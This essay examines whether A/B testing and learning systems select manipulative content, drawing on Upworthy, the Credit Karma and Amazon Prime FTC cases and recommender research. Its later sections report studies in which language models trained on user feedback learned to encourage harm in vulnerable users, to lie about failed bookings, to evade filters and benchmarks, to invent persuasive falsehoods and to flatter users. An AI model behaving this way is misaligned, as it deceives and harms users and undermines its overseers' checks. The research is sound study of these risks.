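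Meta (2022) describes a related problem on Instagram. Software that sent daily digests to the people most likely to click them raised the click rate, but a large portion of the digests went to users who were already active, many of whom would have seen the same stories anyway. The click rate therefore overstated how useful the notifications were.

Other long experiments have reversed in the same way:

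- Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking of a random group's feed, including the ones that demoted clickbait. After a month those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more items shown to them. After two years they were less active.
- YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.
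- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought that the public literature overstates such reversals because they make better stories. At Netflix, an analysis of 200 tests found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a significant result had turned into a significant result in the opposite direction. When Pinterest tested badges for more than a year, the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5% but never became a loss.

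If reversals are rare, they give the reply less support. They may be rare because most winning variants are harmless and leave little to correct, because people stay even when a variant manipulates them, or because two months is too short for a reversal to appear. The participants did say that reversals are more common in a few areas, including changes to content quality, so the correction may well work best on things like clickbait. But it depends on somebody running the long test, and few tests last that long.

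Measuring retention in a short test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) describes a model in which more users stay during the test even though the change permanently damages the platform's ability to keep them. In an invented example, 98% of heavy users and 50% of light users stay from one month to the next, and a new variant changes these figures to 97% and 55%. With equal numbers of each, monthly retention rises from 74% to 76%, so the variant wins. But the average heavy user's stay falls from 50 months to 33, while the average light user's rises only from 2 months to 2.2. Across both groups, the average falls from 26 months to under 18. A one-month test doesn't show this fall because the small loss among heavy users compounds over the months that follow.

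### When they stay

The reply works best where people can notice a problem, blame the product for it and easily switch to another. Search engines are a good example, since a competitor is a click away. Games also seem to fit. Sigerson and colleagues' participants listed "hyper monetization" in games among the cases where long-run effects reverse, since it raises revenue at first and then drives players away.

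Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that hid 82% of ads for some of them. Hiding them raised the time those users spent on Facebook by only 6%. Ads are not manipulation as such, but the result suggests that a platform can become much more or less pleasant without much change in how long people use it.

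Lock-in may be part of the explanation. Someone whose friends, photos or purchases are all on one platform loses them by leaving, so resentful and contented users can look the same in the retention figures. Some of those who do leave move to another platform owned by the same company. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomized experiments run before the 2020 US election. According to Northeastern University, people who deactivated Facebook spent about four more minutes a day on Instagram, which Meta also owns.

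David Lazer, one of the researchers on the same experiments, told the university that people were "still feeling better off" without the apps. If people feel better without a product they normally use every day, their daily use is weak evidence that it is good for them. Yet retention metrics record daily use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for early signals that users will stay, and finds that saving items and exploring them in depth predict retention better than browsing many items superficially. Using these signals is an improvement on counting clicks, but the paper also treats a faster return as a step towards retention, and people return quickly to products they struggle to stop using as well as to those they enjoy.

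The reply fails most plainly with forgotten subscriptions. A customer who doesn't remember signing up pays every month without complaining or cancelling, at least until they read a bank statement. Until then, they count as perfectly retained by any measure of paying customers. In Brignull's case of the carelessly worded subscription offer, a longer test would only have made the offer look better.

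When the user is a child, the person a message works on may not be the one who pays or decides. A child may not recognise pressure from a game character as pressure, and a parent may learn about it only from the bill. The parent can supply the correction by deleting the game, but may never look at the bill or may find it easier to pay.

Measuring over a longer period can even make the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can't get anybody addicted in a single step, but one that optimizes over many steps could gradually shift a user towards heavier use. An operator that measures visits over the next year instead of clicks this week stops selecting messages that drive people away, but it also starts selecting for whatever keeps them coming back, whether that is a good lesson or a compulsion.

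## What have real tests been found to select?

If the selection argument is right, the winners of real tests should lean towards manipulation. Companies rarely publish their tests, so the evidence comes from a few unusual sources, including an archive that one news site released and internal documents that a regulator obtained. A survey of websites can show only that a tactic is common, and while an experiment can show that the tactic works, neither shows that a company adopted it because it won a test.

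The shopping survey by Mathur and colleagues, for example, is evidence only that dark patterns are common. The law professor Lior Strahilevitz (2022) noted in a set of slides, *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, that their prevalence suggests but doesn't prove that they work. Companies presumably wouldn't keep a design that lost them money, but they also copy each other, and a company may use a countdown timer only because a competitor does.

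### Negative words in Upworthy's headlines

Upworthy, a news site founded in 2012, grew quickly by testing its headlines. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) examined 22,743 of its tests from January 2013 to April 2015. They excluded tests in which the headline didn't vary, many of which compared pictures. The remaining 12,448 tests covered 53,699 headlines, which people saw 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times.

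The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". Since all the headlines in a test belonged to the same story, comparing them separated the effect of the wording from that of the subject. The researchers also registered their hypotheses before they got the main data, so they could not fit the hypotheses to the results.

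In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. The result held with two other sentiment dictionaries, and despite Upworthy promoting itself as a positive news outlet.

The results for particular emotions don't fit the usual picture, in which tests favour whatever frightens or enrages people. Sad words increased clicks, but words associated with fear reduced them, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may have more influence on what people share in public than on what they read in private. (An exploratory analysis did link outrage, as a mixture of emotions, to more clicks.)

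A negative headline isn't necessarily manipulative, since many stories are about bad things. In one test, 0.92% of people clicked on a headline that asked them to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss. Only 0.21% clicked on the alternative, which told readers who support the troops to sacrifice at least 12 minutes for them. The second headline is much closer to a guilt trip. This is a single test, and the first headline also gave people far more information about the story, but the result shows that an informative headline can get more clicks than one that pressures readers.

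In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) analyzed 43,932 headlines from Upworthy's tests that had been shown 164 million times. They found that negativity and language that draws attention to group identities each added to a headline's success. This isn't an independent replication of the earlier study, because the headlines come from the same archive and two of the researchers worked on both.

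Negative wording therefore performed better in the Upworthy tests. The site ran the tests to choose between headlines, so its choices probably leaned towards negative wording, though only slightly. An average headline got about 3,800 views and 52 clicks. Chance would typically move the click count by about seven in either direction, while one more negative word would add about one click. The effect is too small to see in a single test and becomes visible only when somebody combines thousands of them, so the editors could have read every winning headline without realising that the tests favoured more negative ones.

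### Dark patterns in a controlled experiment

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, directly measured how well dark patterns work. They surveyed large samples of American adults, weighted to match the online population by age, race, gender, region and education, and offered them a fictitious identity protection service. One group got a plain offer. A second got mild dark patterns, such as an "accept" button marked as recommended and extra steps for refusing. A third got aggressive dark patterns, which also made people who refused sit through screens of information and answer a confusingly worded question.

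People who saw a mildly manipulative offer were more than twice as likely to sign up as people who saw a plain one, and people who saw an aggressive version were nearly four times as likely, according to the University of Chicago Law School. A small A/B test would detect effects this large. If 10% of people accept the plain offer and 20% accept the mildly manipulative one, a test with 200 people in each group gives a z-score of about 2.8.

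The mild version was less likely than the aggressive one to make people angry. A company that tested all three offers and used complaints as a guardrail metric might therefore reject the aggressive version and keep the mild one.

The experiment shows that manipulative variants can perform much better. It doesn't show that testing selects them, because the researchers deliberately wrote the manipulative versions. A doubling is also not a safe estimate for a live website, because the participants were answering a survey and made one decision about a company they would never deal with again.

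### Political emails and ranked feeds

In *Manipulative Tactics Are the Norm in Political Emails*, Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected more than 300,000 fundraising and campaign emails that over 3,000 political campaigns and organisations sent during the 2020 US election cycle. They looked for six tactics that senders use to get people to open an email. Three are plainly deceptive, such as formatting the sender's name so that the email looks like part of an ongoing conversation. The median active sender used these in 5% of its emails. The other three, such as sensational clickbait, pressure people or exploit their curiosity without directly deceiving them, and the median active sender used those in 37%.

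The researchers collected emails at different locations in the US and found that senders were refining the tactics through A/B testing. This is better evidence than the shopping survey because it shows the tactics and the testing in the same emails. The study shows that manipulative tactics are common and that senders test them. But recipients can't see how many other people opened an email, so the researchers couldn't tell how often the manipulative version beat a more honest one.

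Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) came closer to observing selection in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In early 2023, they compared, for each user, the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm with the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets largely by how likely the user was to click, like, reply and so on. The researchers then asked the users about both sets.

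The algorithm showed users more emotionally charged tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. When the researchers instead ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, though it may have shown people fewer views they disagreed with.

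Here an optimizer selected content that raised engagement without pleasing the people who engaged with it. The optimizer was a ranking algorithm, but an A/B test that measures engagement has the same limitation, because it also counts angry and delighted replies alike. It is less clear whether the result was manipulation. Many of those tweets expressed sincere anger, and a hostile tweet can still give its readers reasons.

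### Credit Karma: the word that won

Company records can show what a test compared and what the company did with the result. Credit Karma runs a website and app where people can follow their credit scores, and it advertises credit cards and other financial products to them. From February 2018 to April 2021, it told many members that they were "pre-approved" for a card. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against the company in 2022.

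According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2022), the card companies had not already approved these people, and for many of the offers they refused almost a third of applicants. Applying also triggered a formal check of the applicant's credit report, which in many cases lowered the credit scores of people who were then refused.

Credit Karma tested the word "pre-approved" against wordings that described the person's chances, including one that called the odds "Excellent", and "pre-approved" drew more clicks. (The size of the increase is redacted in the public version of the complaint.) "Excellent" was a generous description of the odds when a third of applicants were refused, but it still implied that refusal was possible. The test counted clicks, and the refusals came later from a different company, so they couldn't affect the result.

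The winning word changed how many people applied and what they expected. The refusals alone don't show how much harm it did, because people who clicked on "Excellent" odds might have been refused just as often.

The FTC alleges that Credit Karma attributed the extra clicks to the certainty that "pre-approved" conveyed, and that it deliberately used the claim to influence people. In its training materials, the company warned customer service staff to expect refused applicants to ask, "How is that possible?!?!?!" One support employee told an exasperated customer that if people only had a good chance, "then we should call it that". The company did mention in some emails that approval wasn't guaranteed, but in a footnote more than 20 lines below the first "Apply now" link.

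Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million and to stop making such claims. The order became final in January 2023, and the FTC sent more than $2.5 million to consumers in October 2024 (FTC, *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*). The case was settled, so no court decided whether the allegations about the test were true. If they were, this is a clear example of an A/B test in which a misleading variant beat a more honest one and the company kept the misleading one.

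### Amazon Prime: the versions that lost

The Amazon case is more detailed and mostly concerns honest variants that lost. Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes fast delivery and video streaming, cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year in 2023. Amazon offered it to shoppers during checkout, often several times. On one page that they couldn't skip, a large orange button with a label such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" signed them up. To refuse, they had to find a less conspicuous link with wording such as "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping", which is much the same trick as the invented shop's "I hate saving money".

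The FTC sued Amazon in 2023. Its *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by the number of subscribers, and that this department regularly tested new checkout designs. The FTC says that some employees knew people were joining by accident, proposed "clarity" improvements to prevent it, and persuaded management to test such changes in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time, subscriptions fell and management reversed the changes.

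The 2018 experiment, part of an initiative called Project Lucent, tested three changes on a small share of American customers:

- The sign-up button read "Start your 30-day FREE trial" instead of "Get FREE two-day shipping".
- The link for refusing read "No Thanks" instead of "Continue without fast, free shipping".
- The price and the automatic renewal appeared outside the fine print.

The individual results are blacked out in the complaint, but the FTC says the changes reduced subscriptions. In September 2018, executives met to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The Prime department opposed changes that would lower its numbers. Another department, which studied customers' complaints, supported them, and Amazon judged that department partly by how many "frustrations" it eliminated. The Prime department then ended the project.

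The dispute went to a more senior executive, Russell Grandinetti, in June 2019. A memorandum for the meeting warned that "customers sign up without knowing they did". According to the FTC, Grandinetti told staff not to fix the problem unless they could do so without lowering subscription numbers. This was a guardrail metric in reverse, because it protected subscription numbers from a change that would make sign-up clearer to customers. But if some people are subscribing by accident, a change that stops them will almost certainly lower the number.

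An internal memorandum from 2020 said that clarity projects kept ranking too low in priority to go ahead because they "right size" the membership to people who had meant to join, which reduced the total. The FTC also quotes a draft memorandum warning that clarifying the sign-up process would cause a "shock" to business performance. One employee complained that colleagues congratulated each other on changing a headline's colour but "don't notice we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for".

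A fall in subscriptions doesn't prove that all the lost subscribers would have joined by mistake. "Get FREE two-day shipping" may be a more attractive label than "Start your 30-day FREE trial", even to somebody who understands both. The test alone can't show which shoppers avoided an unwanted subscription because of the clearer page and which were put off one they would have liked. The FTC's case also rests on other evidence, such as Amazon's surveys of people who cancelled, some of whom said they had never meant to sign up.

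### Leaving Prime

Amazon called its online process for cancelling Prime "Iliad", after Homer's poem about a long war. The process began with a button labelled "End Membership", but customers then had to confirm on three successive pages that they wanted to leave. The FTC alleges that Amazon measured Iliad's success by the number of cancellations it prevented. That measure would count a customer who gave up halfway through the same as one who had changed their mind. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) describes evidence that many customers who entered the process and failed to cancel used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days.

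The FTC says that employees developed simpler versions and that executives slowed or rejected them because they hurt the business. The changes that went ahead followed outside pressure. Amazon relabelled one misleading button "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, partly in response to concerns from the European Commission, but American customers didn't get the new label until October 2022. A two-page version arrived in the United States in March 2023, in response to regulators. A former Amazon employee testified that the company had also made signing up clearer because of the FTC's scrutiny, as Yuan (2025) reported in *Amazon clarified Prime subscriptions after US FTC scrutiny, ex-researcher says*.

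### What the court decided about Amazon

Amazon disputed much of this. Several employees testified that only a small number of people joined Prime by accident. The three executives the FTC sued along with the company said they didn't believe the sign-up and cancellation pages were deceptive. Amazon also presented survey and expert evidence that customers understood the pages and could complete the cancellation process.

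On 17 September 2025, the judge decided some of the questions in advance and left the others for trial:

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Did Amazon take billing details before disclosing Prime's terms? | The judge ruled that it did, in violation of the law on online subscriptions |
| Were the terms clear and easy to notice? | Left for the jury |
| Did customers give informed consent? | Left for the jury |
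| Was it simple to cancel? | Left for the jury |
| Did management undo clearer pages because subscriptions fell? | The FTC's allegation, with no ruling |

The ruling against Amazon concerned the order of the pages, not the experiments, but the judge discussed one relevant result when considering whether the executives could be personally liable. He wrote that Neil Lindsay, who ran Prime for several years, knew that changes to the sign-up button had reduced the number of people enrolled without their consent. He held that Lindsay and another executive, Jamil Ghani, would be liable if Amazon was, and left Grandinetti's liability to the jury.

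The parties settled on 25 September, after the trial had begun, so the jury never reached a verdict. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, which the FTC divides into a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, and could no longer use one that said "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Project Lucent had tested a plain "No Thanks" seven years earlier. The law firm Willkie (2025) noted that Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

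### Did anybody know what had won?

Neither company case fits the thought experiment, in which nobody wanted or foresaw the manipulative influence. If the FTC is right, people at Credit Karma had read the word "pre-approved", seen that it won, worked out why, and heard from customers it had misled. People at Amazon had seen both the confusing page and the clearer one, and knew how many subscribers they would lose by using the clearer one. The philosophers' puzzle requires a winning variant that stays in use without anybody realising that it works by misleading or pressing people.

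Amazon learned about accidental sign-ups by asking people why they were cancelling and by watching customers shop. Credit Karma heard about its problem through customer service. A company that collects no such information will know only which version won the test, and companies have reasons not to look closely. According to the FTC, when a program manager at Amazon raised the problem in a long email chain, a vice president replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email".

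Someone who learns how a variant works and then keeps it has made a choice, even if the variant began as an accident. So a winning variant that someone understands is much less puzzling than the thought experiment, and most people would easily find someone to blame.

Nobody has counted how often a manipulative design wins a test without anyone at the company noticing the manipulation. Legal cases are a poor guide because they are bound to overrepresent the companies where employees knew. Regulators build cases from memos, emails and test reports in which employees discuss what they know. A company where nobody had noticed would leave few such documents and might never attract a regulator's attention.

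The most extreme version of the thought experiment, in which nobody sees the winning variant, is probably rare in ordinary A/B tests, because one person usually writes each variant and another approves it. It is much more plausible when software assembles the messages, as it did for the delivery app that Jeunen and colleagues studied. But their study doesn't document such a case, because they measured app visits and orders, which don't show what the successful messages had in common.

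A milder form of ignorance is probably far more common. Someone reads the winning wording, sees the result and moves on to the next test without asking why it won. Brignull's carelessly worded subscription offer is an example.

People can also know about every winner separately and still miss what the winners have in common. Upworthy's editors wrote the headlines and could see all the results, but the advantage of negative words was too small to show up in any one test. Outside researchers found it only by analyzing more than 12,000 tests. On Twitter, nobody could have read all the tweets that the algorithm chose for each user, and only an audit showed which kinds it favored. Of the cases researchers have documented so far, these two come closest to selection that nobody intended, although a gloomy headline or an angry tweet is a weaker example of manipulation than a hidden subscription.

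## What changes when the optimizer is an AI system that keeps learning?

The tests at Credit Karma and Amazon compared wordings that people had written, and they counted immediate responses such as clicks and sign-ups. A learning system can also account for how today's message affects what a user does next week, and if it includes a language model, it can write the messages itself.

Taking account of later behaviour usually requires reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, gets a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy, or π for short, and training looks for the policy with the highest value of

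J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second and so on, and E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, as in an ordinary bandit algorithm. With a higher γ, anything that makes a user generate more reward later also increases the total. Douyin's notification system already optimizes for a total of this general kind.

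### How changing the user can pay

Suppose a video app earns one point for every minute a man watches. He likes woodworking and will watch 6 minutes of a woodworking video. He is lukewarm about conspiracy theories and will watch only 4 minutes of a video about one, but watching it will give him a taste for them, and the next day he will watch 9 minutes of another.

| Shown on both days | Day one | Day two | Total |
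|---|---|---|---|
| Woodworking | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Conspiracy theories | 4 | 9 | 13 |

A one-day A/B test would favor woodworking. A system that maximizes the two-day total would choose conspiracy theories, losing two minutes on the first day to gain three on the second. If the second day is discounted by a factor γ, the totals are 6 + 6γ for woodworking and 4 + 9γ for conspiracy theories, so the system would choose conspiracy theories whenever γ is above two-thirds. If the new taste lasts, the undiscounted ten-day totals are 60 minutes for woodworking and 85 for conspiracy theories.

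This is a preference shift, a change in what users want caused by the system serving them. Nobody told the software to change the man's tastes, but they affect later rewards, so changing them is one way to raise the total. A preference shift isn't always bad. If the second kind of video had taught him the piano, the numbers could have been identical and few people would have objected.

### Early experiments with simulated users

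Researchers studied this problem in recommender systems before chatbots became popular. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. For example, inflammatory stories might drive moderate readers away or change the interests of the readers who stay.

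A recommender that learns only from immediate results cannot discover that this improves later results. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and showed that a second layer of optimization can reveal it. In one toy task, software had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so zero was the best prediction for both. But predicting above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable, and so easier to predict later. With ordinary training, the software learned to predict zero. The researchers then trained many copies at once, and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This could produce software that predicted above 0.5, because copies that had done so earlier were scoring better when the copies were compared.

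An operator does something similar when it A/B tests two whole recommenders and keeps the winner. A recommender that happens to shift its users' tastes in a profitable direction will have an advantage if the test runs long enough for the shift to affect the results, even if neither recommender plans ahead.

In a simulation of news recommendation, the same copying procedure made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations changed users, the result shows only that training can exploit such changes where they exist. The same limitation applies to Kasirzadeh and Evans's *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), which found that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, could learn to recommend media in a way that altered simulated users' preferences.

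*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons why some tastes may be more valuable to a platform than others. The platform may have more content for them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. In the paper's simulation, a recommender that used reinforcement learning pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only the next choice did the same, but less strongly. Short-sighted systems can therefore shift preferences even if they gain nothing from planning to do so.

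Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences, or influence them in other undesirable ways, in practice. Later experiments studied language models, and many of these also used simulated users.

### Software that writes the variants

An ordinary A/B test can select a manipulative message only if someone has written it or its parts. A language model can keep producing new messages indefinitely, and training can make the next batch resemble the messages that performed best in the last one.

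In the model of the best of 20 variants, with equal spreads, the winner had an expected b (the helpful part) and m (the manipulative part) of 1.32 each. Suppose that software writes 20 new variants centred on the winner, keeps the best of those and repeats. If the spread stays the same, each round adds another 1.32 to both, so the expected m is 6.6 after five rounds in total. Somebody choosing once from the original pool would almost never find a variant with an m that high. The gains can't continue forever, but they are no longer limited to the best message a copywriter happened to think of.

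The 2023 survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* found that researchers had widely used reinforcement learning to optimize ad text directly for measures of performance. One method from 2020 learned from pairs of ads in the same group whose click rates differed by more than 10%.

A large test on Facebook followed. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model called AdLlama, which rewrites advertisers' text for them. All five researchers worked for Meta when they built it. They began with past ads that had the same picture, title and targeting but different wording, and labelled the wording with the higher click rate as the better one. From these pairs they trained a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to a rewrite y of an ad x. They then trained AdLlama to maximize

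r(x, y) − β × drift − α × length.

The drift term penalizes the model for moving too far from its original writing style. The researchers added the length term because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Length is easy to notice and penalize. If the model had learned to exaggerate slightly, someone would have had to compare its ads with the products to find out.

From February to April 2024, the researchers gave some of 34,849 American advertisers AdLlama and the rest a model that only imitated well-written ads. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% interval for that increase is wide, from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations.

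The results cover only clicks and the number of ads, so the ads could have become more informative or more misleading. A reward model trained on many comparisons could learn patterns as small as the advantage of negative words in Upworthy's headlines, and apply them to every ad it scores. Nobody has shown that AdLlama learned such a pattern.

The model in the Facebook study was also limited because it trained once on old data rather than continuously on responses to its own ads, and because a person had to choose each variation before it ran. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of the model's own ads back into training, which would let it try kinds of text that no advertiser had used.

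### Training a chatbot to please its users

Unlike a one-line ad, a chatbot can influence a person by responding to what they have just told it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that rarely gave harmful answers. It held thousands of conversations with simulated users, played by other language models, and each user gave it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They then trained the model to produce more replies like the popular ones and fewer like the unpopular ones, and repeated the process with the new version.

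They used four settings, and in the basic version all the simulated users could be won over by harmful replies:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Strongly tempted by drugs, violence or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
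| Advice | Unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Asks a politically loaded question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, it raised ratings because users gave bad ratings when they heard about an error. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The advice setting works like the conspiracy videos, because changing what the user does raises a later reward, though Williams and colleagues admit that the setup is unrealistic.

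Not everybody who talks to a chatbot about drugs will reward it for encouraging them, so in the therapy setting the researchers made most users give sensible feedback and let only a few reward harmful replies. The background stories of these few hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while answering the rest appropriately. It still learned to do this without the hints about gullibility, as long as something else in the background stories distinguished the two groups.

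In an ordinary A/B test, a reply that pleased two people in a hundred and put off the rest would lose badly. The trained model, like a contextual bandit, could vary its reply from person to person. An operator who read a hundred of its conversations at random would find about two bad ones and might take them for glitches.

### What happened when the researchers tried to fix it

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of it, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

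The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, this removed the obvious lies, so training selected a subtler tactic that the filter missed. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned instead to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

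Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. On benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the trained models often scored no worse than the original. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no differently from the original. The safety examples sometimes improved benchmark scores without making the model much safer, which is arguably worse than no effect.

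The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when this required misreading what the user had said. This text is hard to interpret because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answer.

The same harms appeared in another model family, Gemma-2, including a version with 27 billion parameters, but all the users were still simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that this limitation matters less than it seems, because their result would hold even if only a small minority of real people rewarded harmful replies. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

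Their experiments are weaker evidence about gradual preference shifts. The researchers trained the model on conversations of only one or two exchanges. When they tried to optimize over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. They think better methods would make long-term manipulation more effective, which is plausible, but they did not show it.

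Developers have since begun to test for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends tests that Google had reported for its Gemini 3 Pro model. People in the United States, Britain and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health, and some of their decisions had real stakes. The researchers separately measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. This separation is useful because a model can try to manipulate people and fail.

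*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that leading models don't have a stable tendency to manipulate. In tasks where a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do, manipulation depended mainly on the reward for it and how readily the user tolerated it. In tasks that involved distorting facts, it depended mainly on how difficult the manipulation was. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about another. If a system keeps learning from its users, a good result also applies only to the version tested.

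### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

Rewards other than user ratings can also cause trouble. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win customers, votes and online engagement. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people with different personalities compared two versions of each message and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict what the simulated people had thought of both versions.

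The models had instructions to stay truthful. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked their messages for five kinds of problem. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
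| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harm on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. Some of the invented details were small. One sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description had not mentioned, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But the tenth rate, Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts became more popular.

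The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is correct, but it describes an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts by one of the two models. The abstract also pairs some results from different models, such as Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share and Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

The link between winning and misleading is also weaker than the study's title suggests. With the first training method, Qwen's sales pitches won barely more often, but their rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. If there was one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is an increase from about 9 pitches to 15. Because the win rate barely changed, the audience's preference for false claims can't easily explain the increase.

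El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, which shows that success with a simulated audience can carry over to real readers. The result doesn't show that false claims caused the preference. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches had been flagged, so most of its advantage probably came from something else.

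### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case with real users comes from ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, then withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

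OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. The update added another reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

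Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations and an A/B test on a small number of users. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured it, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

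The A/B test was a poor check on this mistake. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and how much people used the model. If training on ratings had made the model too agreeable, a test that counted ratings would tend to show an improvement. Only the expert testers found any sign of trouble with the new version.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

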